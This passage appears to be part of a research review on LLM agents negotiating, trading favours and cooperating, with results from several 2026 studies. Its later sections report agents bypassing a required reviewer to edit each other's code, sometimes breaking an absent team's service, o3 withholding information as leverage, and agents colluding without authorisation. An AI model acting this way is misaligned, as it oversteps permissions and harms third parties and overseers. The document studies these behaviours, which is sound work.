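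One weakness is that the score uses the best result an agent has had so far, so an agent that has never done well can seem near its best. Demir and colleagues also chose by hand how much more responsibility the more powerful agents should bear, which is itself a judgement about fairness.

### Bargaining over stated payoffs

Most negotiation tests of language models put the payoffs in the agents' instructions, so that researchers can tell how good a deal is. In the simplest tests, the agents negotiate a price. The instructions give the buyer's agent the highest price its owner would pay and the seller's agent the lowest price its owner would accept, and the difference is the gain the two sides can share. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) points out that any deal captures the whole gain. The results therefore depend on whether the agents agree and how they split the gain.

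*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) pitted five models against one another in such a test. The table shows each model's average share of the gain in the deals it reached.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% |

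The models reached a deal in 86 to 98 per cent of negotiations. The two strongest, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the most, both as buyers and as sellers. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Sellers took 63 per cent of the gain on average, a split that would not be fair under any rule that treats the two sides alike.

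In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models bargained over supply deals with private information. They captured 95 per cent of the possible gain when they could talk freely and 93 per cent when they could exchange only structured offers. Buyers got 53 to 55 per cent of the gains on average, which is close to an equal split. The split varied more between individual models. Without conversation, the buyer's share rose from 40 to 64 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 51 to 46 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. According to *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 got slightly better prices when the other side couldn't send messages, and reached a deal about as often.

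Agents do much worse when a contract can waste part of the gain. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) gave models 160 such tasks and counted a deal as efficient if it came within about 5 per cent of the best possible total. A Claude model managed this 21 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 15 per cent. Only about 8 per cent of either model's deals were both efficient and fair. The fairness standard was loose, as it set a minimum for the product of the two gains, which the Nash solution maximises, and a deal could pass with one side taking 72 per cent of the total.

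Agents sometimes miss better deals because they split everything equally, as in the chores example. In an example from *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two agents with opposite tastes get a total of 300 if they halve two goods, and 400 if each takes all of the one it prefers. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse result than was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often and GPT-5 Mini least. Agents seem to use this rule of equal numbers because it saves them from asking what the other needs.

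Many models also seem to return favours. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the other party had cooperated, and 4.5 per cent of the time after it hadn't. For GPT-4o, the figures were 67 and 18 per cent. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that five models followed their own last move more closely than their partner's. As long as both sides have been cooperating, an agent that repeats its own last move looks like one that returns favours.

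Findings about people are a poor guide to how AI agents behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with earlier results from human players. In prisoner's dilemma studies, people cooperate between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, whereas each model either cooperated far more often or never did. In the ultimatum game, where one party proposes a division and the other can reject it, only one model matched the average human offer of 40 per cent.

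### Help that costs nothing

If giving a favour costs nothing and both sides want to maximise the same total, they have nothing to bargain about. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models in this situation. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Sending a piece was free, and the sender still had it afterwards. Every copy had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

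The researchers also ran versions in which the system automatically sent or answered each agent's requests. The table shows how many tasks five of the models completed, as a share of the number possible with perfect play.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
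| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

When answers were automatic, o3 did almost perfectly, so it understood the game. In the normal game, it treated information as something to trade. About 39 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When Yadav and colleagues gave the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information, o3's output almost tripled, to about half of the maximum. GPT-5-mini gained more from a plain list of steps, which doubled its output. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no relation to how well the group did.

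Withholding explains o3's poor results better than o3-mini's. In the normal game, o3-mini sent 95 per cent of what others asked for, and it did badly only when the system made every possible request. The large number of requests may have been part of the problem. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Agents with different owners can have good reason to hold something back. If Ana's agent gives its searches away, it has nothing left to trade for computing time. The models that bargained in this test behaved as if they had separate owners, although their instructions gave them a common goal.

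### Trading real belongings

Project Deal tested AI agents by having them trade people's own belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated for them without consulting them again. In the market whose deals were carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One deal was a favour in which an employee got to spend a day with a colleague's dog for free.

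In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

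People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of 28 people who had Opus in one parallel market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and the market wasn't very competitive. Because the goods were real, nobody knows exactly what each item was worth to its buyer and seller, so we can't tell how many good deals the agents missed or which rule of fairness their prices resembled.

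### Estimating what people would agree to

An agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day can't ask everyone affected by each one. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it should estimate what those people would agree to. Contractualism is the view that we should act on terms that everyone affected would accept under fair conditions. A "resource-rational" agent puts in only as much effort as the decision deserves. It could arrange a real negotiation, simulate one, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule based on earlier agreements.

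In one version of the idea, the agent picks the method with the highest value of

(expected product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method).

Suppose Ana's agent has a standing rule of trading one search for two hours of computing. Under this rule, five searches for ten hours give gains of 30 and 20, a product of 600. By simulating a full negotiation, the agent could find the Nash solution of ten searches for ten hours, with a product of 1,000. The simulation is worth running if its cost is less than 400. But if Ben measures in units a tenth of the size, both products are ten times larger, and the simulation is worth running at any cost below 4,000. Subtracting a cost from the product therefore makes the choice of method depend on units, even though the Nash solution does not.

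Levine and colleagues tested four models on 240 invented cases that an AI agent might face. In half of them, following the usual rule was right. In the other half, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule, for example by opening an unreachable colleague's protected file. Models told to follow rules used little computing but did badly on the second kind of case. Models told to simulate bargaining got almost every case right but used the most computing. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computing.

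This shows that models can follow such instructions, but it's weaker evidence that the answers were right, because Levine and colleagues decided which answers were correct using the same ideal of mutual benefit that they asked the simulated bargainers to apply.

### Making failed bargains less harmful

Agents may also commit themselves to demands that can't all be met. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before seeing what the other has done. The agenda sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for research on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with, and that don't require them to agree on what is fair.

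One example is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Ben's agent might threaten Ana with drumming at night. Ana could design her agent to care slightly more about keeping some worthless file than about preventing the drumming. Ben's agent would then rather threaten to delete the file, as the Center on Long-Term Risk explains. It would get about as much from this threat as from the original one, but Ana would lose only a worthless file if the threat were carried out. This makes conflict less harmful, but it doesn't make Ana's share any fairer.

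A second approach is to keep the original demands but add a fallback in case they conflict. Suppose Ana's agent insists on equal gains of 27.5 each, while Ben's insists on trading favours one for one, which would give her 20 and him 50. Without a fallback, they don't trade. With a fallback in which Ana's agent does about 5.9 favours and Ben's does about 8, she gains 20 and he gains 27.5, which is what each would get by accepting the other's demand.

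DiGiovanni cites a 2024 result that, under certain assumptions, each party would choose to use a fallback at least this good. Armstrong suggested the same division for people with different ideas of fairness. Here too, once the demands conflict, Ben's agent loses nothing by demanding even more.

DiGiovanni names three risks of this kind:

- A party that accepts the fallback may demand more, because failure now costs it less.
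- A party that rejects the fallback may demand more from those who accept it.
- The parties may insist on different fallbacks, which is a new bargaining problem.

An agent can deal with the first risk by accepting the fallback only if the other agent's demands are no higher than they would have been without the fallback. To do this, it has to verify what the other agent would have demanded in a situation that never arose. The 2024 result also assumes that the parties commit independently of each other.

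Developers could also rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, if a war between AI systems had left no humans alive, a ban on AI systems changing their goals without human approval would stop a surviving system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. He also reports anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

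### What changes when the parties are software

Software can keep exact records, so agents could use tallies that would be too complicated for neighbours, such as tallies with a different price for each favour or prices that change with the balance. They can also exchange favours much more often. If agents had an opportunity for a favour every minute instead of every week, the 253 weeks that Ana had to expect with ten chips would become just over four hours.

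Owners can also copy agents easily, which makes it easier to create false identities. An agent may not be able to trust a partner just because both are copies of the same model. In Yadav and colleagues' test, all ten agents were copies of the same model, and the copies of o3 still withheld information from one another.

Two agents that can inspect each other's code can make promises that people can't. Each could commit to helping if and only if the other has made the same commitment, so neither has to help first and trust the other to reciprocate. This works for a short program that controls a tally. It is much harder for a language model, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour by reading its code.

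The owners may not honour the bargain their agents made. If Ana cancels her database subscription while her agent owes Ben's agent 20 searches, Ben's agent can't collect them. Ben may also never have wanted to lend his computer at any exchange rate. In Project Deal, the participants had agreed in advance to go through with whatever their agents arranged.

With three or more owners, there may be no arrangement that all of them would keep. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a standard test, called the core, for whether independently owned agents will keep working together. A division of their earnings passes if no group of owners could do better by leaving. Suppose any two of three agents can earn €90 together, and all three together also earn €90. However they divide it, some pair gets at most €60 in total, and that pair could earn €90 without the third.

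### Favours at other people's expense

Owners can limit what their own agents do, but outsiders usually can't. Choudhury and colleagues studied pairs of coding agents with separate tasks in a shared project and no common reward. Each agent could change only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer was unavailable, the agents often made changes for each other instead. Across four models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5), they did so at least once in 59 per cent of runs. In a version based on real software projects, they did so in 95 per cent of runs.

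These favours weren't part of an exchange, since one agent always needed help and the other never did. In about half of cases in the first version, the helper acted on a request meant for the reviewer. In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service that an absent team relied on, though there was always a safe alternative. On those tasks, 44 per cent of favours harmed the absent team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused almost no such harm, while the other models' rates ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

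The researchers then tried several remedies with GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks, but the remaining favours were just as harmful. Telling agents to change only what their own task required ended all favours, including the harmless ones. Showing agents which changes had broken another team's work cut the share of harmful favours from 44 to 21 per cent without making favours rarer.

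The agents set a rule aside when everyone seemed likely to benefit, which is roughly what the harder cases in Levine and colleagues' test call for. But the agents didn't know the absent team would be affected, and an agent can't include someone it doesn't know about in a simulated negotiation.

Collusion is more deliberate, because the parties cooperate to gain at someone else's expense. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier research on agents that coordinated secretly or for economic advantage, and an incident at OpenAI in which agents coordinated without authorisation. They also cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which agents came to break rules through repeated interaction, although nobody had told them to. Two pricing agents would be well suited to the chip scheme that lets firms keep prices high without talking, since it requires patience and an exact memory. The coding experiments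 don't show whether agents would discover such a scheme, because the agents in them had no way to repay a favour.

Even the trade between Ana's agent and Ben's could harm an outsider. The company that runs the property database sold access to Ana, not to Ben, and it may lose a customer because her agent runs searches for him.
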